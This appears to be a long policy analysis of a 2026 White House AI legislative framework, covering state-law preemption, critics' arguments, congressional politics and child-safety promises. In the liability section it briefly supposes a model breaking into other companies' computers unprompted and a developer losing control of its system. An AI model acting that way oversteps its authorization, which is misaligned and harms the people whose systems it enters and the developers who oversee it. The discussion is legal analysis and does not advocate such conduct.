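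A reader can accept this step without believing that AI threatens human survival. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* identifies the same gap in protection against AI help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and uncontrollable model behavior. No sector regulator would set mandatory safeguards for general-purpose models, which would leave industry-led standards that a handful of chief executives could drop at will. The center points out that Anthropic had already overhauled its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing dangerous capabilities, and that OpenAI had dissolved its alignment team.

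Mowshowitz's claim that the framework "actively rules out creating a method to deal with frontier AI risks" needs a qualification. At the federal level, the framework rules out only one method, a new rulemaking body. Congress could still write duties into a statute, as California did, and have an existing department enforce them, although it would have to argue that the result was "minimally burdensome". The framework forbids states to act but only leaves out federal action, so Congress could fill the federal gap by adding to the plan without rejecting the rest of it.

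Mowshowitz expected that if Congress overrode the states now, it would "probably never" add federal rules for frontier models later. His November point about leverage explains why. As long as states can pass their own AI laws, AI companies have a reason to support a federal law that replaces those laws. After preemption, the companies would lose most of that reason, and safety advocates would have little left to trade.

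Mowshowitz also saw a problem with the framework letting states keep enforcing their general laws against AI developers and users. He was glad that AI would not be an automatic shield against existing law, but courts and agencies would then apply old rules that were written without AI in mind and differ from state to state. He thought this could increase the overall burden of regulation. If so, the White House would be removing two nearly identical laws on frontier risk in the name of ending a patchwork, while leaving a much larger patchwork of older laws in place.

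### The exception he would accept

Near the top of the review, Mowshowitz wrote that he could see himself accepting a bill based on the framework if it made an exception for state laws on frontier risk and Congress wrote the rest well. His sentence begins with "either" but gives only this option. The missing alternative was probably federal rules on frontier risk, since he had asked for those in November.

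The exception would leave SB 53 and the RAISE Act in force while Congress overrode many other state AI laws, but it would add no federal duties for developers. Mowshowitz was therefore willing to accept federal inaction on frontier risk, as long as the federal government didn't stop states from acting. In November he had endorsed the view of Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, that the rules for frontier models should be largely federal and could then replace similar state laws. He rejects preempting state laws on frontier risk without federal rules to replace them.

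His comments on occupational licensing confirm this, because he wanted Congress to preempt more state law there. The framework would stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that are legal without it. Mowshowitz worried that a state could get around this by requiring a license to practice medicine "in any form" and then applying the requirement to AI. He called such licensing "essentially the worst policy" and hoped Congress would draft the clause to prevent it.

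But he also saw a problem with making whatever is legal without AI legal with it. Some activities are harmless only because they take effort. A person who writes one complaint to a public agency does no damage, but the same person with an AI system could send a hundred thousand different complaints in an afternoon. A state might reasonably want a rule for that, which the clause would make harder to defend.

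The exception contradicts the framework's flat statement that states should not regulate AI development, so meeting Mowshowitz's condition would have required the White House to give up one of its main demands. But he recalled in November that David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, had once said SB 53 would be acceptable as a federal framework. If Mowshowitz remembered correctly, Sacks had already accepted the substance of what the March document lacked.

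The Senate vote count also gave the White House a reason to bargain. The Institute for Law & AI calculated in 2025 that a preemption bill would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had moved to strike the 2025 moratorium, but Lawfare reported that she said the new framework "identifies key areas to address". CSET expected both the administration and Congress to shift their positions over time, and Mowshowitz's condition was a fairly modest counteroffer in such a negotiation.

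### Would developers escape responsibility for their users' crimes?

Some of Mowshowitz's claims go further than his main argument needs. For example, the framework recommends that states not penalize developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. He concluded that a developer would be "utterly not responsible" for its users' illegal conduct, no matter how negligent it had been. He also wrote that nothing in the framework would hold developers responsible at the federal level.

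The word "utterly" is wrong because the clause limits only the states, and the framework does not ask Congress to repeal any federal law. Federal prosecutors could still charge a company that knowingly helped a customer commit a federal crime, and the Federal Trade Commission could still act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

However, existing federal law would not fill the whole gap. Liability for helping with a crime generally requires knowledge and intent, and Mowshowitz was writing about negligence. Americans mostly sue over negligence under state law, and no general federal negligence law would take over if states could no longer apply theirs. His claim could therefore be close to true for a careless developer, but only if judges decided that "penalize" includes lawsuits for compensation and that the clause overrides the exception for general laws. The White House left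 both points open.

He also overlooked the White House's request in Part I that Congress require AI services that minors are likely to use to "implement features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation". This would give companies a federal duty to guard against crimes committed by third parties. That is more than nothing, though the duty is vague and has no stated penalty, and the White House warns Congress against "open-ended liability" in the same part.

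The clause also protects a developer only when a third party has broken the law. When a family sues because a chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide, the complaint is about the product's own behavior. If a model broke into another company's computers without anyone asking it to, its developer could not blame a criminal user. The clause would mainly weaken state law on misuse, such as when a customer uses a model to plan an attack, and would do much less to protect a developer that lost control of its own system.

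### Would nearly all state AI laws fall?

Mowshowitz also wrote that the White House wanted to keep states out of AI almost entirely, and he dismissed the exceptions as few and harmless. He called Part VII "The Moratorium". Sacks had rejected that word in an earlier defense of preemption, insisting that it was neither an "AI amnesty" nor an "AI moratorium" in a post collected in Ben's Bites' *David Sacks says AI preemption won't apply to state laws*.

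Sacks has a point on paper, because the main clause covers only state AI laws that impose undue burdens. For example, a law might require a customer-service chatbot to say that it isn't human if someone asks. The exception for general laws wouldn't protect this law, since it applies specifically to AI. But it would cost companies almost nothing and wouldn't regulate how anyone develops a model, so a judge who applied the framework's words could easily let it stand.

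Mowshowitz answered that "in practice" the White House meant all state AI laws. This prediction about how Congress and the courts would use the text has some support, because a hostile judge or attorney general could fit a great many laws under the undefined "undue burdens" or the vague test of global AI dominance. But it fits the 2025 moratorium better than the framework. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that the moratorium would have "virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation and replaced it with nothing", even with its exception for generally applicable laws.

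Some of the exceptions aren't harmless either. States run police forces and public schools and buy a lot of software, and the framework lets them set requirements for their own use of AI. California might refuse to buy models from developers that don't publish a safety framework. A developer could give up the state's business, and it might argue in court that California was using its purchases to regulate development. But a state with a large enough budget would keep some influence over how frontier developers behave.

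Mowshowitz's argument is stronger on the laws that matter most to him. The bar on regulating development would probably cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the framework has no substitute for them. Lawyers who advise companies reached a similar overall judgment. In *Big Headlines, Modest Impact*, Farmer, Brigagliano and Kubik (2026) told clients of the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend that the United States might soon eliminate its varied state AI laws and put little in their place.

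Mowshowitz was less convincing about motive when he called the framework "largely an attempt to kill SB 53 and the RAISE Act", because those two laws on frontier risk were among several targets. The administration certainly disliked SB 53, which the draft of the December order had criticized without naming. But the framework's clause on the use of AI fits Colorado's anti-discrimination law far better than either of them, and Trump had singled out Colorado in the final order.

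### What he added a week later

Mowshowitz criticized the framework more harshly when he returned to it in *AI #161 Part 2*. He saw a "complete dismissal" of frontier risks, both in the framework and in the speeches of the Republicans who praised it. He wrote that their plan was to avoid looking at the problem and hope it would go away. His original review was more accurate because it acknowledged the recommendation on national security agencies as an exception.

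Mowshowitz made a better point about government contracts. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, had drafted contract terms for companies that sell it AI, and the public could comment until 3 April. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert he quoted, noted that the framework does not cover federal procurement and warned that officials would end up governing AI through contracts, with less transparency and fewer ways for companies to object. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought the administration was already violating its own framework this way. He predicted that a government that declines to regulate AI through legislation will end up regulating it by other means.

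Under the framework, the federal government would still have power over AI developers, because it is a very large customer and can threaten to stop buying. It could use that power to demand safety tests, or to punish a company that refused a request from the military. With a published statute, every developer would at least know the same rules in advance and could appeal to a court. In November, Mowshowitz had feared selective federal enforcement, and bargaining over contracts makes that even easier.

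He also stated his view of preemption more precisely than before, endorsing Nat Purser's proposal that Congress override state law only on those aspects of AI where it has made a deliberate decision. Congress can decide to have no rule at all, and he again used occupational licensing for AI as his example. To preempt state transparency laws, Congress should pass a federal transparency law, or at least make "an active specific case" that none should exist.

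By this standard, the White House could have satisfied him in principle without copying SB 53. It could have argued that public safety frameworks and incident reports do more harm than good, and asked Congress to decide that nobody should require them. He would surely have disagreed, but Congress could have examined the argument. The White House explained why states should stay out of AI development, but not why the federal government should stay out too.

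## Was the framework meant to divide the people worried about AI?

The White House gave no explanation. On the day of the release, Transformer wrote that the framework "appears designed to drive a partisan wedge" into the loose coalition of people who had become worried about AI. On this reading, the White House offered Republican voters something on the AI problems they cared about, ignored what Democrats and safety groups wanted, and hoped that Republicans would stop working with them.

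### A coalition with little in common

The coalition included safety groups such as ARI, child-safety campaigners, Democrats concerned about discrimination by algorithms, and Republicans who distrust large technology companies or want to protect their states' powers. They agreed on little except that Congress should not stop states from acting on AI.

That was enough in 2025, when Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organize more than 130 advocacy groups and, separately, 260 state legislators against the moratorium. The consumer group Public Citizen also counted 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. The Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals opposed it too, CalMatters (2025) reported. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide, also opposed it and wrote to Congress the week before the vote. Afterwards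 Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, celebrated on social media, writing, "This is how you take on big tech!"

Frontier risk was a small part of the coalition's public case. In a letter to Senate leaders on 30 June 2025, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) described its work as children's online safety, consumer protection and responsible innovation. When Brad Carson of ARI explained why the moratorium had failed, he mainly cited laws protecting children, artists and consumers, and listed "tech transparency measures" last. Safety groups therefore owed much of their influence to people with other concerns. If the White House could satisfy the parents and musicians, it could ignore the safety groups much more easily.

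A similar alliance opposed the attempt to use the defense bill to preempt state AI laws. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* lists state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers as opponents. Transformer gave its view of the result in the headline *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

After two defeats, the White House had an obvious motive to break up the coalition. Ted Cruz had already treated the opposition as partisan when the moratorium failed. He blamed China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", according to Brown and O'Brien, who noted that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who opposed the moratorium. But none of this shows what the White House intended in March.

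### What the White House chose and what it left out

Transformer's main evidence is the framework's choice of topics. It argued that the White House had focused on the issues that matter most to Republican voters, such as child safety and data centers, and had added "key conservative AI talking points" about censorship. Its list of what the framework left out is accurate, except that the framework does include a recommendation on national security agencies and a request to study how AI changes work.

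We can't tell from a list of omissions why the White House left topics out, but we can ask whom each omission would disappoint. If it wanted to separate Republicans from the rest of the coalition, we would expect it to have dropped the topics that only Democrats and safety groups cared about. The middle column of this table mostly follows Transformer's account.

| Topic left out | Who had raised it | Likely effect of leaving it out |
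|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | Democrats | Disappoints Democrats and few others |
| Biological risk and loss of control | Safety groups, and Senator Blackburn in her draft | Disappoints safety groups and some Republicans |
| Large-scale job losses | Both parties | Disappoints people in both parties |
| Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms | Critics in both parties | Disappoints both, including Blackburn, who wants to end it |
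| Chip exports | Republicans in Congress who opposed letting China buy advanced chips | Avoids a public fight among Republicans |

Only algorithmic bias clearly fits the idea that the framework was meant to divide the people worried about AI. Leaving out chip exports makes more sense as a way to keep Republicans together, since they were already arguing about the issue. Omitting Section 230 could even have pushed Republican critics of the technology companies toward the coalition. Carson, who also leads a network of political action committees focused on AI safety, called the framework "230 on testosterone" because of the protection it would give AI developers.

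Some of the other missing topics aren't obviously associated with either party. Kraus noted that the White House proposed nothing on telling AI-generated content from human work, or on how the federal government should buy and use AI. A simpler explanation for most of the gaps is that the administration wanted few new rules for AI companies, and most of the missing topics would have required some. It made exceptions for children and electricity bills, where public pressure was probably too strong to resist.

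The topics the framework did include were not especially Republican either. Third Way, a center-left think tank, dismissed the framework as light on solutions, but its *Statement on the White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credited the framework with gesturing toward "widely shared priorities", such as protecting children and keeping energy costs down. Kim and O'Brien, writing on the same day as Transformer, said the framework "appeared designed to appeal" to some AI-wary members of both parties, which is almost the same wording as Transformer's but the opposite conclusion. They quoted Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, who saw "an attempt to build a larger tent". Both readings of the framework's purpose are inferences from the same three pages. Kim and O'Brien also quoted David Sacks, who helped prepare the recommendations,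 but only on the patchwork of state laws and the next step in Congress, not on how the White House chose its topics.

Part VII is better evidence of a partisan choice. Its clause on burdening the use of AI would threaten the anti-discrimination law that Colorado Democrats passed. The White House thus went beyond ignoring algorithmic bias and asked Congress to override the best-known state law on it. But preemption would have hurt Republicans too. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reported that the framework put the federal government in conflict with both blue and red states that had passed AI laws.

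### Two days after the Blackburn draft

Transformer also found the timing suspicious, because the framework came out two days after Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft. It inferred that the White House wanted to "counter Blackburn's bill" and give Republicans a single message.

But the White House was preparing the framework before Blackburn published anything. *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026), published on 27 March in the policy newsletter AI & Tech Brief, said its writer had broken the news two weeks earlier that the framework's release was near. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026), published the day she released her draft, also reported that the White House was preparing its own plan. It is at least as likely that Blackburn hurried to publish first. She was running for governor of Tennessee, and Axios described the draft as her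 case for leading the effort in the Senate.

A source told Axios that Blackburn had been working on the draft with the White House and expected a long negotiation. Blackburn had said that Trump asked her to introduce the plan, according to *Blackburn Releases Framework for AI Rulebook* (Mitchell, 2026). When Mitchell asked whether the White House supported it, a spokesperson replied only that it was having "productive conversations with legislators". This reply neither endorsed nor rejected the plan, which left the White House free to publish something different two days later.

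The two documents also share most of their topics. Blackburn organized her draft around four Cs: children, creators, conservatives and communities. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had five, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) lists as child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. Both lists closely resemble the December order, which mentions children, censorship, copyrights and communities. The White House had therefore settled on most of its topics three months before Blackburn's draft, so it can't have chosen those topics in response to her.

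The White House could still have wanted to replace Blackburn's answers with its own. National Law Review's *The White House Releases National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) found that the documents differed on copyright, developer liability and Section 230, and that the White House's position favored the industry more on all three. Four sources told Transformer that Cruz would lead the push for a bill that followed the framework. He had promised his own plan by the end of April and had opposed Blackburn in the fight over the moratorium. If Transformer's sources were right, the White House preferred Cruz to Blackburn, but both are Republicans, so that preference is little evidence of whether it planned to turn Republicans against Democrats.

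### A party to unite before the midterms

Transformer's remark about a single Republican message suggests a rival explanation, that the administration was mostly trying to unite its own party. Republicans had split over preemption in 2025. Democrats were expected to win at least one chamber of Congress in November 2026, so the White House had a few months to agree on a bill with fellow Republicans.

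The two explanations overlap, because Republicans who rally behind the White House also leave the coalition. The explanations differ in what would count as success. Making AI a partisan issue would help someone who wants to divide the coalition, for example by giving the party something to campaign on. It wouldn't help someone who wants a law, because Republicans would need Democratic votes in the Senate. If the framework had driven away every Democrat, the state laws would have stayed in place.

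The one way around this was a budget bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. The moratorium's backers had used one in 2025 for that reason, and a united Republican Party could try again. But most of the framework has little to do with the budget, and Senate rules make it hard to put such provisions into a budget bill.

The administration had also talked to Democrats. Maria Cantwell, who had moved with Blackburn to strike the moratorium, told AI & Tech Brief that she had met Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, several weeks earlier to discuss a national standard. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* mentions administration advisers who were cautiously optimistic about a bipartisan solution. This is weak evidence that the administration was not planning to make AI a partisan issue.

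The aim of uniting the party explains more of the evidence than the aim of dividing the coalition, especially why the framework omits chip exports and covers topics that Blackburn had also chosen. The motives may well have been mixed, since several people worked on the framework and some of them may have been pleased to leave Democrats with little to support.

### How the two parties responded

House Republican leaders responded within hours. In the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and three committee chairmen promised to act on the framework and said they looked forward to "working across the aisle". That promise was easy to make, so it is poor evidence of a bipartisan plan.

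Sen. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who had done most to defeat the moratorium, also welcomed the framework. "Today, the Trump administration gave us a road map for AI," she said on the day of the release, adding that her own bill was "the solution America needs" (The Washington Times, 2026). A month later, in her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), she presented the draft bill as a way to turn the framework into law.

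Blackburn had moved toward preemption before the framework came out, although the result looks like the one Transformer predicted. The December 2025 outline of her bill already offered to preempt state laws on catastrophic risk in exchange for federal duties. The framework did not change her objection to preemption that left children and musicians unprotected, but it gave her a presidential document to attach her bill to.

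Democrats were divided. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York called the framework "written by Big Tech, for Big Tech" in a statement that Common Dreams published. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI, was milder. His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026) praises steps on child safety and energy costs but calls the framework a half-measure that lacks protections around "AI models and agent safety". So a moderate Democrat complained about the same gap as the safety groups, which suggests that leaving out frontier risk had not isolated those groups.

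Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was more receptive to the White House. In a statement that AI & Tech Brief obtained, she said she was committed to "a federal standard that works" and wanted it to assure people that AI is safe and "will not endanger our national security". She endorsed none of the framework's provisions but was prepared to negotiate, while the newsletter reported that Democratic leaders in the House were very skeptical.

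The clearest partisan response was the GUARDRAILS Act, which Representative Don Beyer of Virginia and four other Democrats introduced in the House on 20 March, the day the framework was released. It would repeal the December order. In *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, Beyer's office accuses the White House of trying to override state laws without putting "clear, enforceable guardrails" in their place. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans’ Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards* (2026), lists 35 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans. Six senators, all Democrats, introduced the Senate version on 26 March, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress. One was Chris Coons, who had worked with Blackburn on a bill against AI replicas of people's voices and likenesses.

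It is unfair to compare the GUARDRAILS Act's list of 35 Democrats and no Republicans with the 99 to 1 Senate vote in 2025. The senators in 2025 were removing a provision from a bill, while a Republican who joined the GUARDRAILS Act would have had to support repealing an order that Trump had signed three months earlier. A Republican could dislike preemption and still refuse to do that. Beyer had also probably started lining up cosponsors before anyone in Congress had read the framework, since the bill was introduced the day the framework was released.

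The framework did not quickly unite Republicans. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* reported that they still disagreed about copyright, data centers and protecting children online. A Los Angeles court had just found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive. Representative Kat Cammack of Florida said the verdict was not a "bombshell", while Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called it "hugely significant" and wanted Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors. Democrats also disagreed with each other. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called a proposal by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt AI data center construction "idiocy".

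### Did opposition become more partisan during 2026?

Preemption was already partly partisan before the framework. In December 2025 a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on harm to children online, and Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* noted that the broader bills exposed disagreement between the parties over preemption. Any change in 2026 has to be measured from that disagreement rather than from the 99 votes.

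The best evidence that preemption had not become a simple party question came in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' AI commission refused to support the draft because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and that Scalise, a Republican leader, said he would look to a different Republican, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation.

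Outside Congress, the labor federation AFL-CIO, the civil liberties group ACLU and the safety group ARI all opposed the draft's preemption. Safety advocates, unions and civil libertarians had also been on the same side in 2025. Roll Call names no evangelical group or conservative governor this time, but that is weak evidence that the coalition had narrowed. They may have lost interest, or the reporter may have picked three prominent names.

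On other AI questions, politicians crossed party lines. In June, Sanders proposed that the federal government take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies. Trump told reporters the same week that he would soon discuss government stakes with the companies. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill on the oversight of frontier models with four other sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

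Votes in Congress provided little new evidence. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, expected no vote on AI regulation soon. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), by late September the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Members of Congress therefore never had to take a recorded position on the framework's preemption clauses before the elections.

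Open opposition to preemption in Congress probably did become more Democratic in 2026. Blackburn, its best-known Republican opponent in 2025, was now promoting a national rulebook, and only Democrats had signed the GUARDRAILS Act. But the evidence is a few public statements and one list of cosponsors, and members have other reasons to stay close to their party in an election year. The framework's role is even less certain, because Blackburn's move began before it and the Democrats were planning for the next Congress. Representative Ted Lieu of California, another co-chair of the commission, said in June that it would have an AI plan ready by the end of the year for "when Democrats are in control". After Democratic gains in the midterms, Smith (2026) thought in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the patchwork of state laws would survive but that a federal standard was still possible.

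## Did the framework break a promise to children, artists and communities?

Parents and musicians had helped to defeat preemption in 2025, and local resistance to data centers was growing. In the December order, Trump promised that a national AI law would look after these groups. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, argued in *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (Carson, 2026) that the White House had gone back on its word. The article appeared in Tech Policy Press on 3 April, two weeks after the framework came out, and expands on two shorter attacks that he made on the day of the release.

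### What the December order promised

Trump made the promise in two places. One is the opening section of the order, as published in the Federal Register, where he wrote that the national framework should ensure that "children are protected, censorship is prevented, copyrights are respected, and communities are safeguarded". These aims are so broad that one could argue almost any set of recommendations serves them.

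Section 8 is more exact. It lists child safety and most data center infrastructure, but not copyright, among the areas where the recommendations should not preempt state AI laws. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that three days before Trump signed the order, Sacks posted that states would still be able to regulate child safety and local AI infrastructure, while copyright would stay a federal matter.

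The White House promised children both federal protection and the survival of state laws. It promised local communities much the same, but its only promise to artists was the three words about copyright. Carson quotes only the opening section, although section 8 better supports his case on children. The promise was political, because the order states that nobody can enforce it in court.

### "Mad Max" and Section 230

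In the statement that MacKenzie published on 20 March, Carson made a comparison with *Mad Max*, a film series set in a lawless wasteland. He was most disturbed that the White House both wanted to ban state AI laws, as he put it, and advised Congress against "open-ended" liability for harm to children. Neither the states nor Congress would then give an injured family a new way to hold a company responsible.

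His summary leaves out a qualification. The White House warned against open-ended liability "that could give rise to excessive litigation". That wording would still allow a fixed fine for a company that skips a required age check. But families usually want to sue for compensation, which a fine paid to the government doesn't provide. For that, they would have to rely on older law, such as negligence and product liability.

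Carson also called the framework "230 on testosterone" that day, referring to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability. If someone posts a false accusation on a social media site, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but generally not the site. Technology companies have defended this protection for three decades. Transformer saw a similar shield in the framework's clause on third parties' unlawful conduct.

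Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a newsletter post proposing a federal AI law, points out that ordinary liability law already applies to AI systems in a way it never has to most internet services. The framework would therefore give AI developers a partial liability shield that they now lack.

This shield would be stronger than Section 230 in some cases and weaker in others. It would cover more kinds of wrongdoing, since the framework's clause applies to any crime that someone commits with a model, including fraud and hacking, while Section 230 applies to what users post. But Section 230 also blocks many federal lawsuits, while the clause restricts only the states. The clause also wouldn't help a developer whose own chatbot harmed a child, the kind of case Carson writes about most.

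### The duty of care

Carson's main example of a missing federal protection is the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that children's groups have promoted for four years. A duty of care obliges a company to take reasonable steps against harm but doesn't list them, so regulators or courts judge afterwards whether the company did enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), the Senate version would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing their features, in order to prevent harms to minors such as sexual exploitation, eating disorders, suicidal behavior and compulsive use.

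In 2024 the Senate passed a package with this duty by 91 votes to 3. House Republicans left the duty out of the package they moved through committee on 5 March 2026, with every Democrat on the committee opposed, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). The White House framework, published two weeks later, didn't mention the duty either, but Carson took the warning about "ambiguous standards" and "open-ended liability" as opposition to it.

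That was a reasonable reading, because a duty of care is open-ended by design. The warning can also be defended without sympathy for the industry. Some civil liberties groups argue that the duty might violate the First Amendment, presumably because a platform that fears lawsuits over eating disorders could remove lawful posts about them.

It is also unclear how far the duty would cover AI. The House bill applies to services whose main purpose is sharing what users post, and whose users can search for and follow each other. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time doesn't fit this description. The Senate version adds video games, messaging apps and video streaming, which don't obviously include chatbots. Even if the White House had endorsed the whole bill, children could still have lacked clear protection from AI companions.

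The framework did propose some federal rules for children, which Carson doesn't discuss. It called for age checks, but these only had to be "commercially reasonable", and a parent's statement could be enough. It also called for features against sexual exploitation and self-harm, and asked Congress to confirm that existing privacy protections for children limit what AI companies may collect for training and targeted advertising.

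The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) argued that this gets the balance right, because age checks are among the hardest rules to apply state by state. In *Quick React*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) welcomed the limits on children's data but called the language on safety features a "squishy standard" that would let companies decide when and how to protect anyone. Mowshowitz thought that age checks were the right compromise if Congress did them well, but that most of the rest was written to win applause and had no plan for carrying it out.

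By June the White House seemed to have changed its position on the duty of care. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that it was offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for preemption of state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn said she was grateful that the White House had "signalled its support for the duty of care", according to The Star's *Children’s online safety bill gains traction in US Congress* (2026), though she was negotiating with the White House and had an interest in saying so. Even so, the House passed its package without the duty on 29 June, while a Senate committee approved a bill that included it on 5 August.

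Carson was right that the framework offered weak federal protection, but wrong to treat it as offering none. The order had promised only that children would be protected, without specifying how.

### Two sentences about state laws

The promise about state laws was much more precise. The order exempted state *AI* laws on child safety, which are almost by definition not general laws. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, suspected that the administration had deliberately chosen broad wording to include laws on chatbots as well as AI-generated sexual abuse material. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also read the order as leaving child safety alone, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI Bill of Rights will move forward* (2025).

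The White House addressed these laws twice in the framework, in different words. In Part I, it asked Congress to let states enforce their "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material, even when AI generates the material. This request would not protect a law written specifically about children and chatbots. Mowshowitz agreed with the request but found it "remarkably narrow".

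Part VII lets states keep the power to enforce laws of general applicability, "including particular laws to protect children". The word "particular" is ambiguous. It may mean "certain", in which case Part VII repeats Part I. But a state could argue that it means the opposite of "general", so the White House must have wanted to spare laws made especially for children. The first reading is narrower and fits the grammar better, because "including" makes the children's laws examples of general laws. Courts might still disagree, given that the Institute for Law & AI thinks four preemption experts could give four different answers about what counts as generally applicable.

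Carson quotes only the sentence in Part I. The table shows how much depends on this choice.

| State law | December order | Framework, as Carson reads it | Framework, read in the states' favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban on child sexual abuse material | Not affected, since it isn't an AI law | Survives | Survives |
| Parental consent before a child uses a companion chatbot | Exempt | Falls | Survives |
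| Published plan to protect children from chatbots | Exempt | Falls | Probably survives |
| Check of training data for abuse images before a model's release | Exempt | Falls | Doubtful, because states may not regulate AI development |

Carson exaggerates when he writes that the framework "outright bans" such state proposals. A law without an exemption is preempted only if it fails one of the tests in Part VII, and some mild rules on chatbots might well pass. But the order said that the recommendations would not propose preempting child-safety AI laws. "Broken promise" is a fair description for state laws on child safety, because the framework subjects most of them to a test, with an undefined standard, that they were supposed to be spared.

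### Punishment after the harm

Carson also objected that the framework would let states act only after a child had been hurt. A state could punish people who share abuse images, he wrote, but it couldn't check the training data for such images before a model's release or make a company test a chatbot's safety first. He compared this to letting families sue an airline after a crash while banning tests on planes.

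He blames the rule limiting states to generally applicable laws, but the bar on states regulating AI development supports his argument more directly, and he never quotes it. He also makes the states' remaining powers sound weaker than they are. General laws would still bind developers, so a state could presumably prosecute a company that knowingly kept abuse images in its training data, though it couldn't require an inspection to find them.

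The comparison with planes is stronger than Carson makes it, although it partly supports the other side. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the states, certifies airliners before they carry passengers, and the White House could cite this as proof that the federal government should do such testing. But the framework has no federal equivalent for AI models.

### Utah and Florida

Carson also judged the White House by its conduct, pointing to its opposition to AI bills in two Republican states. The Utah bill, HB 286, came from Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work for Google. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for* describes it as a close copy of SB 53 with an added part on children. The bill would have required large developers to publish and follow a plan for protecting minors from chatbots with at least a million monthly users. The plan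 would have had to cover only behavior that could cause death, injury or severe emotional distress, and companies could have decided what to put in it.

On 12 February 2026, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda without giving a reason. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 15 February, officials had also spoken with Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks without offering any changes that would make the bill acceptable. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*, Carson responded that the White House had paid only "lip service" to protecting children.

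The bill never got a vote. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that week to complain about pressure on Utah and other states.

A White House official later told NPR that the administration had never told a state it couldn't enact child safety protections, but did not comment specifically on the memo (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026). The official's claim may be true in a narrow sense, since most of HB 286 was about frontier developers. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that two other Utah bills, on deepfakes and on chatbots that simulate relationships, kept advancing.

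Events in Tennessee and Nebraska support the same conclusion. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 April reported that Republicans in both states had introduced transparency bills like California's, then narrowed them to chatbots after White House officials contacted them. Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, told a committee that his amended bill no longer regulated a company just for being a frontier developer. The White House apparently objected mainly to duties on frontier developers and would tolerate some rules on chatbots. If so, it could have asked Fiefia to keep the part of the bill on children and drop the rest, but it called the whole bill unfixable.

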